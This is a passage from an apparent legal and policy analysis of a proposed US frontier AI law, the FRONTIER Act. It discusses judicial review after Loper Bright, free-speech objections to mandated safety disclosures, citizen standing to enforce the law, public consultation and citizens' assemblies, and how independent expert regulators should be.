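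The Commerce Department could argue that the FRONTIER Act's loose definition of an "imminent" risk covers any dangerous model. Before 2024, a judge might have accepted that interpretation if it was reasonable. A judge today would have to decide whether it was the best one, which makes the emergency power harder to broaden.

*Loper Bright* matters less where Congress has clearly left a choice to the agency. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a court should mostly ask whether those requirements are reasonable and within that mandate. Judges remain reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. If drafters want officials to decide how many attempts a biology test must allow, they should therefore say so in the statute.

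Companies can also challenge rules for longer than before. In *Corner Post*, decided three days after *Loper Bright*, the court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a federal rule begins when the rule injures the company suing. A developer founded in 2033 could therefore contest an audit rule from 2027.

### Free-speech objections to disclosure

A developer might also argue that a law requiring it to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Judges are much stricter when a law requires companies to express opinions.

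In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on free-speech grounds. One required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court blocked this second requirement even though the assessments went to officials and not to the public, so filing a safety report confidentially would not remove the objection. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the AI company xAI also made a free-speech argument against a California law on disclosing training data.

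A law requiring a developer to report facts about its product, such as "We ran this test on 3 March, and the model solved 15 exercises", should be fairly safe from a court challenge. A duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable comes closer to requiring an opinion. The state would have a good answer to such a challenge, since the social media cases concerned lawful speech by users, whereas frontier laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Courts have not settled this question for frontier audits. Legislators should keep the audit, the confidential report to officials and the public summary as separate duties, so that a judge who strikes down one can leave the others in force.

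### Can citizens sue when nobody enforces the law?

Americans generally cannot make an agency enforce the law against a particular company. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, because agencies must choose how to use limited staff. An Illinois resident who reads that a developer skipped its test for biological weapons risks can write to the attorney general, but cannot bring the case themselves.

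Courts will sometimes order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for writing rules, someone harmed by the delay could ask a judge to set a new deadline. People can also petition a federal agency for a new rule and challenge a refusal in court. But anyone who sues must show a concrete injury, and a slight increase in everyone's risk of a future catastrophe will rarely be enough.

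Developers can challenge an agency in court for doing too much, but almost nobody can challenge it for doing too little, so an agency that wants to avoid losing has a reason to do less.

Environmental law offers a partial remedy. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court. An AI law could copy this for breaches that anyone can verify, such as a missing framework or audit summary. People who are denied information they are legally entitled to see also have a better chance of showing an injury, though recent decisions have made this less certain. Letting anyone sue over whether safeguards were adequate would probably lead to expensive disputes between experts, and companies might pay to settle weak claims.

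Dutch law gives organisations more freedom to sue in the public interest. A coalition of civil society groups challenged SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, without first needing the consent of a regulator or attorney general. In February 2020 a court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated citizens' right to privacy, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit.

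### Comments, complaints and citizens' assemblies

Before most federal agencies adopt a binding rule, they must publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. The FRONTIER Act would apply this procedure to the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing of IVOs. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that open consultation prevents regulatory capture when rules are revised. Consultation at least creates a public record of who asked for what, which was missing when New York's legislators dropped their audit clause.

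Public comments changed New York City's rules on hiring tools. The city's consumer department proposed the rules in September 2022, postponed enforcement because it received so many comments, and adopted a revised version in April 2023. The revised version widened the definition of the software covered, required audits to report how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown, and let auditors leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data. The first two changes made the audits more informative, but the third could hide discrimination against small minorities. The department also kept the narrow coverage test, which weakened the law more than any of the changes strengthened it.

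Employers, software vendors and their lawyers can afford to write detailed comments, so a consultation may mostly reflect the views of the best-organised groups. Published audit summaries could help others take part. A researcher who compared three years of summaries might notice that a developer kept postponing the same correction and could send the evidence to a legislator. Complaints would be more useful if the agency had to answer them within a fixed time and publish how many it had closed without action.

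A citizens' assembly avoids self-selection by choosing people at random, as for a jury. Members then have time to hear experts and deliberate. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban the following year. No documented case exists of an assembly changing a binding rule on AI audits.

A citizens' assembly could help decide how much risk is worth accepting for a model's benefits, though it would be poorly suited to checking a biology test. The FRONTIER Act would leave that judgement about risk to private verifiers and the Under Secretary. A hundred residents could consider a few realistic cases and recommend limits, and the Under Secretary could be required to explain any departure from them in writing. The choice of experts and cases would influence the recommendations, so the agency and the developers should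 not have sole control over it.

### Protecting experts without putting them beyond control

If politicians can dismiss an expert for an unwelcome finding, they will probably hear fewer such findings. But voters have no control over how much risk the country accepts if nobody can overrule or remove the expert. OTA's work lost credibility when board members interfered. Keeping its distance later protected the agency, but did nothing to make most members of Congress care whether it survived.

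GAO's position is more stable. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can dismiss the head but the president cannot. This much independence is acceptable because GAO only reports and recommends. An official who can shut down a model should be easier to remove, since a mistake could cost billions of dollars or leave a dangerous system running.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could overrule the Under Secretary on an emergency order. This is reasonable for a decision about acceptable risk, but it would be less reasonable for the Secretary to rewrite the technical assessment to support that decision. Congress could require the experts to send their assessment unchanged to the relevant committees, with a classified part if necessary, and require the Secretary to attach written reasons for disagreeing. The same requirements should apply when the experts recommend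 an order and the Secretary decides not to issue one.
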